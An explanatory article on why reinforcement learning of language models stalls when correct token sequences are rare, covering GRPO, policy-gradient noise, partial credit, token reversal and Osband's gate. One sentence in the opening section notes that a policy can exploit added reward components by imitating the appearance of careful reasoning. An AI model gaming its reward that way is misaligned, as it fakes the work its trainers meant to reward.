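# Why reinforcement learning struggles when correct token sequences are rare

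## How a language model learns from reward, and how rare a correct output can be

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models usually apply it late, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to imitate example answers. It suits tasks in which a finished answer is easy to check. A program can compare the last line of a mathematical solution with the known result, or run code against tests, so nobody has to write out the ideal solution word by word.

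The drawback is that the model learns only from outputs it samples itself, so an output it never produces has no effect on it. When an output is long and earns a reward only if all of it is correct, the chance of sampling a rewarded one can shrink exponentially with length. The model can then train for a very long time with almost nothing to learn from.

### From prompt to reward

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and what it has written so far. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a decision process in which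 the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The only randomness is in drawing the token, since appending a given token always has the same result.

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. One complete sampled output is a trajectory, or rollout. H is its length in tokens, and M is the size of the vocabulary, which is about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and as small as 2 in toy experiments.

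Most current training for mathematics and code rewards only the finished output, giving 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. This is called terminal reward, or sparse reward. Dense reward gives partial credit that rises with how much of the output is right. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) uses two dense rewards for tasks with a known target sequence. The "bag-of-tokens" reward is the fraction of positions that are correct, and the "sequential" reward counts correct tokens only up to the first mistake. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) scores a sentence by how many insertions, deletions and substitutions are needed to turn it into the target. For mathematics, it uses a process reward model, a second model that grades the intermediate steps.

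Partial credit makes reward less sparse, but it is hard to design well. Somebody has to decide what a half-right proof is worth, and Yang and colleagues warn that the policy can exploit each component added to the reward, for instance by imitating the appearance of careful reasoning. Checking only the final answer is simple to specify and harder to exploit, which is why so much training relies on it even though it gives sparse reward.

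### The policy-gradient update

The policy gradient is the rule that turns rewards into changes in the model's weights, written θ. For one sampled token a, chosen after the text s, Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, writes the standard update as

U · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

where πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to that token. The gradient term is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the token's log-probability fastest. The number U, the advantage, sets how far to move and which way: a positive U makes the token more likely next time, a negative U makes it less likely.

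The logarithm comes from differentiating the expected reward, which is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible outputs y, where π(y) is the policy's probability of producing y and R(y) is the reward for it. Since ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), the gradient of that sum is the average of R(y)∇log π(y) over outputs drawn from the policy. A trainer can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling, without differentiating the reward, which would not be possible when the reward is a program that runs tests. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update splits into one term per token.

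In practice, trainers subtract a baseline b, the expected reward, and use U = R − b. The terms ∇log π average to zero over the policy's own samples, so subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the average update unchanged. A well-chosen baseline also reduces the variance of the updates.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, samples a group of K trajectories for the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline b. This avoids the older approach of training a second network, comparable in size to the model, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used groups of 64. In its original form, GRPO also divides the difference between each reward and b by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and it gives every token of a trajectory the same advantage. Each trajectory's own reward is included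 in its baseline, but this does little harm. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the result equals using a baseline from the other trajectories alone, up to a constant factor of K/(K − 1) in the step size.

Suppose that the vocabulary is {0, 1}, the only correct output is 1 0 1, and the policy samples a group of four:

| Sampled output | Terminal reward | Advantage | Partial credit (share of tokens right) | Advantage |
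|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 | 1 | +0.75 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

With terminal reward the mean is 0.25, so the successful output has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the three failures has −0.25. The update therefore pushes every token of the successful output up and every token of the failures down. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, changes the advantages to +1.73 and −0.58 but leaves their signs the same. The update pushes 1 0 0 down as much as 0 1 0, although two of the three tokens in 1 0 0 are right. In this group the successful output offsets the penalty on the opening token 1, which gets +0.75 from the success and −0.25 from 1 0 0, for a net push of +0.5. Partial credit ranks all four outputs and pushes 1 0 0 up.

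If the successful output is replaced with 0 0 0, the four scores still differ under partial credit, and the update still points towards 1 0 1. Under terminal reward, all four rewards are 0, so their mean and every advantage are also 0. *RePO* (2025) points out that GRPO gets no advantage signal from a group whose members all earn the same reward, whether the task is too hard or too easy. When every output in the group fails, GRPO's update contains only a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which is unrelated to the task.

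### The arithmetic of rare success

How often all-fail groups occur depends on p, the chance that one sampled trajectory is correct. Suppose that exactly one output is correct, and let q₁ be the probability that the policy gets the first token right, q₂ the probability that it gets the second right given a correct first, and so on. Then

p = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_H

If the model has the same probability q of choosing the correct token at each of H steps, it produces the correct sequence with probability p = q^H. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over M tokens has q = 1/M, so p = M^(−H).

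If independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, and all K attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^K (*ExTra*, 2026). The last column below gives this failure probability for groups of eight.

| M | H | Possible outputs | Success probability p | Groups of eight sampled per group with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 4.5 |
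| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.098% | 128 |
| 2 | 20 | about 1.05 million | about 1 in a million | about 131,000 |
| 2 | 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 1 in a billion | about 134 million |
| 16 | 10 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1 in 10^12 | about 137 billion |

When the reward is terminal, Kaddour trains on 100 prompts at a time with eight rollouts each, or 800 rollouts per update. A policy that guessed evenly between two tokens would find a correct output of length 10 in about half of its updates. At length 20 it would need about 1,300 updates on average to find one, and at length 30 more than a million.

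A pretrained model picks correct tokens far more often than uniform guessing would, but its outputs can be so long that a flawless one is still rare. A per-token probability of 0.99 gives a 37% chance of a flawless output of 100 tokens and about a 0.004% chance for 1,000 tokens. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites an average output length of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. At that length, even a per-token probability of 0.9999 would give only a 10% chance of a flawless output.

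Surprisal is often easier to work with than probability. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave it. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding surprisals, so an output's total surprisal grows linearly with its length while its probability falls exponentially.

### When the exponential does not hold

Yang and colleagues state that the probability of sampling a correct solution decays exponentially with the length of the reasoning chain. The simplest form of this claim is q^H, where q is the probability of getting each step right and H is the number of steps. It assumes that there is only one correct output, that the model cannot recover from a mistake, and that every step is about equally difficult. Some toy tasks come close to meeting these conditions. In token reversal, where a model must output a random sequence in reverse order, each prompt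 has one right answer and no later token can repair a wrong one. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) describes correct sequences in this task as exponentially rarer as the task lengthens. Ordinary reasoning problems can have several correct outputs, allow recovery from mistakes, and vary in difficulty from step to step.

If N outputs are correct instead of one, a model that guesses uniformly succeeds with probability p = N × M^(−H), and N can grow exponentially with length. For example, if the checker only requires a specific last token, the earlier tokens can be anything, so p is 1/M at any length. A competition problem with many valid derivations falls between this case and that of a single correct output.

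A model that can recover from errors need not become ever less likely to be on track as its output gets longer. For example, if a model goes off track with probability 0.01 at each token and, when off track, gets back on with probability 0.1, its chance of being on track settles near 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%. Without recovery, the same error rate would reduce that chance to 0.004% after 1,000 tokens. Real models correct themselves mid-output, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites this as evidence against the simple picture of exponential decay.

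The same work disputes equal difficulty. It splits an output of n tokens into k key tokens, which carry the long-range dependencies, and the rest, which grammar and context nearly determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. If 20 tokens out of 1,000 are key, each with a 5% error rate, and the others are certain, the output is right 36% of the time. Had all 1,000 tokens carried that 5% risk, success would practically never happen. The exponential survives in this formula, but in the number of hard decisions instead of the number of tokens. If hard decisions grow in proportion to length, the decay with length comes back, only with a gentler slope.

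Accuracy can also fall faster than a single exponential. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models long repetitive tasks and found that accuracy fell this way because errors at different positions were coupled. The formula q^H is therefore a reference case, and the actual probability of a correct output can be higher or lower.

### Exploration, credit assignment and noise

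Discussions of sparse reward often treat three problems as one, though they need different remedies. The group of four outputs shows all three. Exploration is finding a rewarded output that the current policy rarely produces, and it fails when all four outputs fail. Credit assignment is working out which tokens caused the reward, and it goes wrong when the update lowers the probability of the two correct tokens in 1 0 0. Noise is the random variation in the update, since another four outputs drawn from the same policy would have given a different one. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of small diagnostic tests, labelled by issue so that researchers can see which of these problems is holding an algorithm back.

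Zhang notes that when one reward is spread over a whole trajectory, the variance of the gradient grows with the number of actions, and averaging over more rollouts reduces it. Finer feedback improves credit assignment. Zhang judges a single advantage per trajectory workable for reasoning in one response, which has few critical decisions, but much worse for agents that use tools over a hundred turns, where one wrong call early on and dozens of sound later actions all receive the same penalty.

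Poor exploration is hard to fix by drawing more samples. If only one output is correct and the model produces it with probability p, the expected reward is p and its exact gradient is p ∇log p, so the gradient shrinks in proportion to p even with unlimited samples. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a similar result for a long chain of states with a reward only at the far end. If the policy gives the right action a probability below 1/4 at every state, the norm of the exact gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), where H sets the length of the chain, and gradients estimated from random samples will commonly be zero. A tiny gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is nearly perfect or that it almost never reaches the rewarded states.

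This difficulty comes from the method and is not always inherent in the task. Algorithms that explore systematically solve the same chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially. Osband and colleagues found the same difference in their Deep Sea test, an N-by-N grid where random moves reach the reward with probability 2^(−N). Of the three algorithms tested, only the one designed for exploration performed well on large grids. Systematic exploration helps less with token sequences. Many paths through a grid cross the same squares, so a learner can keep track of which squares it has explored, but every prefix of a token sequence is a new state. If only an exact match earns reward and nothing learned from other prompts helps, no algorithm can do much better than guessing outputs one at a time.

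In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) studied a model simple enough to solve analytically, in which an agent chooses a series of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending close to a target. Learning time grew exponentially with the starting distance from the target and with the number of spatial dimensions. It did not grow with the number of time steps. Late reward, which gets much of the blame for slow learning, only added a comparatively short phase in which the agent, having learned to reach the target, straightened its path.

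The result supports treating rarity as the main problem, but longer sequences can still make learning harder for language models. Vastola and Rajan scale the starting policy to keep the spread of end positions the same as time steps are added, so the target is no harder to hit by chance after a hundred steps than after ten. When a token sequence must match exactly, each further token both delays the reward and multiplies p by another factor below one.

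## A single choice with one rare correct answer

In the simplest problem where success is rare, a learner makes one choice instead of a sequence. It picks one of M options, earns 1 for the single correct option and 0 for any other, and then faces the same choice again. Researchers call this a bandit problem. It involves no credit assignment, because one action determines the whole reward. The only remaining factor is p, the probability that the policy gives to the correct option.

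The running example is p = 1/1024, the chance of correctly guessing ten binary tokens in a row. We can picture the learner as picking one of the 1,024 possible ten-token outputs all at once.

### What one sample contributes

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every option. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In the bandit the logits are the only parameters. If the learner samples option a, the direction that raises log π(a) fastest is

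φ(a) = e_a − π

where e_a is a list of M numbers with a 1 in position a and 0 elsewhere, and π is the list of current probabilities. The update is the advantage times φ(a). With a baseline b, the advantage is 1 − b for the correct option and −b for every wrong one.

In *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?*, Osband compares sampled updates with the exact gradient of the expected reward when all wrong options are equally likely. The exact gradient is p times φ(correct), so the update from a correct sample points in the same direction. The update from a wrong sample has a length of about b, and the cosine of its angle with the exact gradient is about p, so at p = 1/1024 the two are nearly perpendicular.

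With b = 0.5 and a policy that gives all 1,024 options the same probability, a correct sample raises the correct option's logit by about 0.5 and lowers each of the others by about 0.0005. A wrong sample lowers the sampled option's logit by about 0.5 and raises each of the other 1,023 by about 0.0005. The correct option's logit therefore rises by the same amount as that of every wrong option that wasn't sampled. The only information in a failure is that the sampled option is wrong.

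### How many samples a good direction takes

A batch of B samples contains about pB correct ones. The components of the updates along the exact gradient add up in proportion to pB. The perpendicular components point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so their total length grows only like √B. Osband concludes that when p√B is well below 1, the batch update has a cosine of about p√B with the exact gradient, up to a constant factor that depends on the baseline. The update's direction is nearly random unless B is much larger than 1/p².

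With p = 1/1024 and a batch of 100, the signal-to-noise ratio p√B is about 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of more than 89 degrees. Making the signal as large as the noise takes about 1/p² samples, or just over a million.

A poor direction costs progress in proportion. Many optimisers rescale the gradient, so that the length of a step depends little on the gradient's own length. For steps of a fixed length α, Osband proves in *Delightful Policy Gradient* that the expected improvement is at least

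α × (length of the exact gradient) × (expected cosine) − Lα²/2

where L measures how sharply the objective curves. At a cosine of 0.01 the first term shrinks to a hundredth of its best value while the second stays the same. The learner then has to take much smaller steps to be sure of improving at all.

The alternative is to discard the wrong samples. Every correct sample in the bandit gives the same vector, so one is enough for a cosine of exactly 1. A batch of B = log(1/δ)/p samples is large enough to contain a correct one with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05 and p = 1/1024, this is about 3,070 samples.

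| Samples B | Expected number correct | Chance of at least one correct | p√B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.01 |
| 3,070 | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,024 | practically 100% | 1 |

The middle row shows the difference best. The batch very probably contains a success, and a learner that updates only on successes moves in exactly the right direction. The standard update includes the same success, but about 3,000 sideways pushes of similar size outweigh it.

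### When the baseline is near zero

All of this assumes a baseline b well above zero. The update from a wrong sample has length about b, so the noise vanishes as b approaches 0. Keeping only the successes gives an update in the same direction as setting b = 0.

A baseline that accurately estimates each prompt's expected reward is close to zero when success is rare. If b equals the true expected reward of 1/1024, a batch of 100 with one success has a signal of length 1 and noise of about 0.01, so the cosine is above 0.999. GRPO's group mean works almost as well. In a group of K outputs with one success, the baseline is 1/K, and if the failures all differ from each other, the cosine is √(1 − 1/K), or about 0.94 for a group of eight. With this kind of baseline, the difficulty is sampling a success at all, and the number of samples needed scales with 1/p instead of 1/p².

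The noisy regime appears when the baseline does not follow the prompt's real difficulty, as with a constant of 0.5 or an average over easy and hard prompts. For his experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Osband uses the sum of the squared probabilities as the baseline, which is the reward the policy would expect if the labels were drawn from its own probabilities. When the model is confidently wrong about a digit, the baseline is near 1 and p is near 0, which is the worst combination.

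Unlike in the bandit, two correct solutions from a language model can differ in wording and method, so they give different gradients. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when a GRPO group has only one success, the success part of the update depends on a single trajectory, with no other successes to average it with.

 

That makes one success less useful than in the bandit, but failures may be more useful. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the group-mean baseline with a fixed advantage of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which is a baseline of 0.5 with the step doubled. With groups of four on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the fixed advantage reached 73.8% test accuracy and the group mean 28.4%, although by the calculation above the fixed advantage should be noisier.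 In one logged run, 69% of the groups contained only right or only wrong answers. Such groups produce no update with the group mean, but they do with the fixed advantage. In the bandit, wrong options are also unrelated to each other and to the right one, whereas a language model's wrong answers share steps and parameters with its right ones, so making one wrong answer less likely may do more than rule out one option in a thousand.

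Learning only from successes also requires a reliable reward. Osband gives the example of two slot machines, one that always pays $1 and one that pays $50 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The second pays only 50 cents on average, but each rare win looks like a discovery. He notes that no statistic computed from one sample's reward and probability can distinguish a lucky draw from a real breakthrough. An unreliable answer checker creates a similar problem. If it accepts one wrong answer in a thousand and p is 1/1024, about half of the apparent successes are false.

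### With sampling removed

Noise and missing successes both come from sampling, so a learner with the exact gradient avoids both. Image classification makes it possible to test whether such a learner does well. *Planning to Learn* (Osband, 2026) treats a classifier as a policy that samples a label and earns a reward of 1 if the label is correct. Its expected reward is p, the probability of the correct label. Because the training data include that label, a program can compute the gradient of p exactly, without sampling any actions.

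The usual way to train a classifier is to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −log p. Both methods push an example in the same direction and differ only in how hard they push. Let z be the log-odds of the correct label, log(p/(1 − p)). Differentiating p and log p with respect to z gives these weights:

- exact policy gradient: p(1 − p)
- cross-entropy: 1 − p

The extra factor p makes a rare success slow to learn even without noise. If gradient ascent moves z directly at a rate equal to the weight, going from p = 1/1024 to p = 1/2 takes about 1,037 units of training time under the policy gradient and about 8 under cross-entropy. The policy-gradient time grows roughly like 1/p and the cross-entropy time like log(1/p), where p is the starting probability. For a single example, an optimiser that rescales its steps can hide this difference, because both gradients point in the same direction.

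With many examples it cannot, because the weights determine how much each example contributes to each step. Osband compares one example at p = 0.9 with another at p = 0.01. The table also shows how much accuracy each would gain if its log-odds rose by 1 or by 7.

| p | Policy-gradient weight | Cross-entropy weight | Gain in p from 1 unit | Gain in p from 7 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
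| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

The policy gradient gives the easy example nine times the weight of the hard one. That is correct if training is about to stop, because only the easy example can gain much in one more unit. With more than about 2.4 units left, the hard example gains more, and with 7 units left it gains nine times as much. The exact gradient does not depend on how much training remains, so it cannot switch to the hard example. Osband proves a general version for two examples at log-odds a and −2a, with 2a units to divide between them. The best plan puts all of them into the hard example, while the exact policy gradient captures only 42% of the available gain at a = 2 and under 3% at a = 5.

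The imbalance also reinforces itself, because improving an easy example increases its p and therefore its share of the next step. In the earlier MNIST experiments, where the learner saw only whether each guess was right, Osband found that drawing more guesses per image reduced the ordinary policy gradient's error only to that of the exact gradient, which was still higher than the error of supervised cross-entropy.

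The gap is far larger on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Osband trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 30 passes over the data with each loss, using the same optimiser and learning rate. The exact policy gradient reached 4.2% expected accuracy and cross-entropy reached 62%, even though expected accuracy is the quantity that the policy gradient maximises. A third loss, which weights each example by the accuracy it could still gain in the remaining training, reached 67.5%, so the policy gradient's weighting of examples is a plausible cause of its failure.

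The ImageNet figure for the exact policy gradient comes from three runs with one training length. The learning rate doesn't explain it, since the result stayed below 5% at every rate tried from 0.0001 to 0.01. The figure may still reflect slow learning more than a permanent barrier, because on MNIST the exact policy gradient trailed cross-entropy after 10,000 steps but caught up by 100,000. Focusing on hard examples can also hurt accuracy. When Osband mislabeled a fifth or more of the MNIST training images, the exact policy gradient classified clean test images better than cross-entropy did, because it gave less weight to the mislabeled images.

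The same weights apply to prompts with a right-or-wrong reward, where p is the chance that a sampled answer is correct. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the weight from p(1 − p) to its square root, which reduces the nine-to-one preference in the table to three to one. Replacing the weight with 1 − p raised a 3-billion-parameter model from about 2.5% to 80% on arithmetic puzzles, compared with 74% for GRPO. The two methods' scores matched up to about 74% and separated only afterwards, when the remaining prompts were the hard ones. In two other set-ups, where the model began at 30% or 40%, the change made no difference. The new weight also penalises outputs in groups where every answer is wrong, so the experiment does not isolate the effect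 of weighting. Other methods also give rare successes more weight, for instance by maximising log p, which *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows is the same as dividing each prompt's gradient by p.

### A chain of choices

A policy that guesses evenly on ten two-way choices in a row, with a reward only at the end, succeeds with probability p = 1/1024, the same as for a single choice among 1,024 options. If q_i is the probability of getting choice i right, the exact gradient for the log-odds of choice i is p(1 − q_i). Each gradient includes p, the probability of getting the whole sequence right, so even a choice that the policy nearly has right improves slowly while it usually gets the others wrong.

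The chain is somewhat easier to learn than the single choice, because the ten choices improve together and each improvement strengthens the gradient for the others. With a separate parameter for each choice, gradient ascent takes about 580 units of training time to raise p from 1/1024 to one half, compared with 1,037 for the single choice. But the time grows quickly with the length of the chain, and for twenty choices it exceeds 200,000 units.

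The standard theorem on this problem is the (1/3)^(H/4) bound from *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, which applies to a chain with four actions per state instead of two. The bound also holds for higher derivatives, up to an order of roughly H/(40 log 2H), so curvature is too small to help methods that use it to escape flat regions. A policy that meets the theorem's conditions falls short of the optimal value by at least about an eighth of the largest value possible. The conditions cover the first derivative only for chains of about 560 steps or more. At 560 steps, the bound is around 10^(−67), too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent.

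Policy gradients can still succeed on chains. The same paper proves that a form of gradient ascent gets close to the best policy in a polynomial number of steps if training episodes start from states spread widely enough to cover those the best policy visits. Starting every episode at the beginning of the chain breaks that condition. The guarantee applies when the policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves. Language models use softmax policies instead, and for these, *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs problems in which plain policy gradient needs exponential time even with exact gradients, a harmless starting policy and well-spread starting states.

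Changing the objective can help. *MADE* (2021) compared four versions of policy gradient on the four-action chain, one plain and three with an added term that rewards varied behaviour. One of the three, which rewards the policy for moving away from regions it has already explored, quickly reached an optimal policy.

The other classical result concerns how a learner chooses what to try. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes the grid problem on which the Deep Sea test is based. A diver starts at the top left of an N-by-N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. The diver reaches it only by moving right N times in a row, and each move right has a reward of −0.01/N. At the start, the diver does not know which of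 the two actions means "right" in each square.

A learner that chooses at random takes 2^N episodes on average to reach the chest, or about 10^15 for N = 50. Making small random deviations from the best-known plan takes at least as long, because the penalty for moving right biases the plan away from the chest. A learner that always follows its current estimates never goes there, because the treasure and bomb cancel out on average, leaving only the penalty.

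A learner that assumes the chest holds treasure until it has seen otherwise solves the problem within N episodes. In each episode it moves right wherever it knows how, reaches a square it has not tried, and learns which way each action moves it there. A learner that guesses at random before each episode whether the chest holds treasure, with probabilities that match its beliefs, needs at most about 2N episodes on average. Both learn from where they land as well as from the reward, so they make progress on every dive that ends without treasure.

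The paper also proves a guarantee for a randomised algorithm on problems with a finite table of states. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy, and over L episodes the expected regret is at most of order

H√(SAHL)

ignoring logarithms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. The expectation is over problems drawn from a particular prior distribution, so the bound does not promise this for every individual problem. The grid has S = N², A = 2 and H = N, and putting those in suggests that the average loss per episode becomes small after something like N^5 episodes. That is about 300 million for N = 50, far more than the 50 that optimism needs but still far below 10^15.

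The bound isn't useful for text because every prefix is a separate state. For 50 binary tokens, S is about 10^15 instead of 2,500, and a useful guarantee requires at least S episodes.

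## Token reversal with partial credit

Partial credit lets a model start learning before it gets a whole sequence of choices right, and token reversal makes it easy to measure how much this helps.

### The task

In *Delightful Policy Gradient*, Osband trains a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to reverse a sequence of H tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of size M. If the input is 0 1 1 0 1, the only correct output is 1 0 1 1 0. Output token t has to equal input token H − t + 1, so each step requires copying one token from the correct position. The model starts from random weights, sees no example answers and learns only from the scores of the outputs it samples.

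He calls the task a controlled model of token-space reasoning, meaning reasoning done by writing text. The model has to read a prompt, keep track of its structure and write a coherent output one token at a time. The experimenter can set the difficulty exactly, since only one of the M^H possible outputs is correct. But reversal has no intermediate results to work out and no alternative routes to the answer, so it tests whether a model can learn to produce a long exact output, not whether it can search for a derivation.

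The original experiments use a tiny transformer with two layers and two attention heads, and two follow-up studies use one with three layers, four heads and about 100,000 parameters. Each training step uses 100 sampled outputs. In the follow-ups, these are ten outputs for each of ten prompts, and the baseline is the mean reward of the ten outputs for the same prompt, as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation. A run of 1,000 steps takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor, and the code is public in Google DeepMind's *egg*.

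A decade earlier, Zaremba and Sutskever's *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (2015) tested reinforcement learning on copying and reversal. The network read symbols from an input tape and wrote to an output tape, using an alphabet of 30 symbols. It learned how to move along the tapes through REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and what to write through supervised training on the correct symbols, which gives more information than any reward in Osband's task. With a general-purpose recurrent network in control, the system learned to copy but never to reverse. It learned reversal only after Zaremba and Sutskever added a direct path from input to output and gradually lengthened the sequences during training. Without this curriculum, it learned nothing beyond sequences of length 5. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2015) used Q-learning,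 which estimates the value of each action, and concluded that the network's capabilities were a greater limit than the search for rewarded actions. Transformers avoid much of that problem because attention lets them look up any input token directly.

### Credit for every token, or only up to the first error

The two kinds of partial credit from the opening section, for every correct token (bag-of-tokens) or only for those before the first error (sequential), score four possible outputs for the input 0 1 1 0 1 like this:

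| Sampled output | Bag-of-tokens | Sequential | Terminal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 1 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 0 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 0 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 1 0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0 |

Bag-of-tokens credit lets every position improve at the same time, because a correct token adds 1/H to the score regardless of the others. But the signal for each token is noisy. With ten binary tokens and a policy that guesses at random, getting one particular token right raises the score by 0.1, while the other nine add noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. A learner that receives only the total score has to average over many outputs to tell which tokens helped.

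Sequential credit makes the model learn from left to right. Suppose the policy already gets the first three tokens of the example right and guesses the last two. Outputs with a correct fourth token average 0.9, while those with a wrong one always score 0.6. The fifth token matters less because it counts only when the fourth is also right. Outputs with a correct fifth token average 0.8, and the others average 0.7. The update therefore pushes hardest on the fourth token, and the model learns the fifth after that.

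At each stage a guess is right with probability 1/M, so the model needs M attempts on average to get the next token right. It needs about H × M attempts for the whole sequence, compared with M^H if it had to guess the whole output at once.

| M | H | H × M | M^H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 29 | 58 | about 537 million |
| 16 | 10 | 160 | about 1.1 trillion |

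These numbers count how many times the model has to find something new by chance. Actual training takes much longer, because one success changes the weights only a little and the model has to learn a rule that works for every input. But training time should grow in the same way.

The estimate also assumes that the model has already learned the earlier tokens. If it gets each of them right only 90% of the time, it reaches the tenth token without an error in 39% of its outputs and the thirtieth in 5%. An untrained model with two tokens to choose from at each position reaches the tenth without an error in one output out of 512. Sequential credit doesn't help with that tenth token at first. It works because the model can learn the early tokens without the late ones. For H = 10 and M = 2, the exact gradient on the first token is about a hundred times larger than under terminal reward, but the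 gradient on the last token is ten times smaller because that token is worth only a tenth of the total reward.

Larger vocabularies slow the start of learning but do not prevent it. With 16 tokens, a group of ten guessed outputs has a 52% chance of containing no correct first token, so in about half of the groups some outputs still score higher than others. Under terminal reward with H = 10, this would happen in almost no groups.

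### Osband's gate

Partial credit determines which outputs score well, and Osband's method changes how the learner uses the scores. It multiplies each sampled token's update by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how surprising the token was and how well the output did:

gate = σ(U × ℓ / η)

Here U is the advantage, ℓ is the token's surprisal, σ is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and η is a temperature that Osband sets to 1. He calls the product U × ℓ "delight". The formula comes from choosing the weight w between 0 and 1 that maximises w × delight + η × (entropy of w). A very high temperature gives every token a gate of one half, which is the ordinary policy gradient with a smaller step. A temperature near zero keeps tokens with a positive advantage and drops the rest.

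Consider a token that the policy gave a probability of 0.01, so its surprisal is 4.6, and compare it with a token that had a probability of 0.9:

| Sampled token | Advantage | Delight | Gate | Gate × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare success (0.01) | +0.5 | +2.30 | 0.91 | +0.45 |
| Rare failure (0.01) | −0.5 | −2.30 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| Common success (0.9) | +0.5 | +0.05 | 0.51 | +0.26 |
| Common failure (0.9) | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.49 | −0.24 |

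The ordinary policy gradient would give all four a weight of 0.5, up to sign. With the gate, the rare success counts ten times as much as the rare failure, mostly because the gate shrinks the failure's weight. A success always gets a gate between 0.5 and 1, so a rare success counts at most twice as much as a common one.

This suits the bandit problem of the previous section, where wrong samples outweigh the rare right one if the baseline is far from zero. The gate also reduces the preference for easy prompts. With a zero baseline, it changes a prompt's weight from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p)/(1 + p), which cuts the ratio of the weights at p = 0.9 and p = 0.01 from 9:1 to a little under 5:1. On MNIST, the gate with one guess per image reached about the same error that the ordinary policy gradient approaches only with many guesses per image, and it closed roughly half of the gap to supervised training.

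The gate does not make a rare success easier to find. Kaddour points out that the weight still shrinks in proportion to p when p is small. In the exact calculation for a single choice, raising p from 1/1024 to one half takes about 1,045 units of training time with the gate and 1,037 without it.

The gate also has little effect at the start of binary token reversal. When both tokens have a probability of one half, the surprisal is only 0.69, so with advantages between −1 and 1 the gate stays between one third and two thirds. It starts to matter once the model has learned some tokens well enough that an error on one is surprising.

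Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016) had already used surprisal in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards*. Their method favoured action sequences whose log-probability was too low for the reward they earned, and it solved multi-digit addition from reward alone. Osband also tried adding surprisal to the advantage instead of multiplying the two. On token reversal, the best of these sums beat REINFORCE but left a regret (the shortfall from a perfect score) of about 0.1, compared with about 0.04 for the product. A sum can favour a surprising token even when its advantage is negative.

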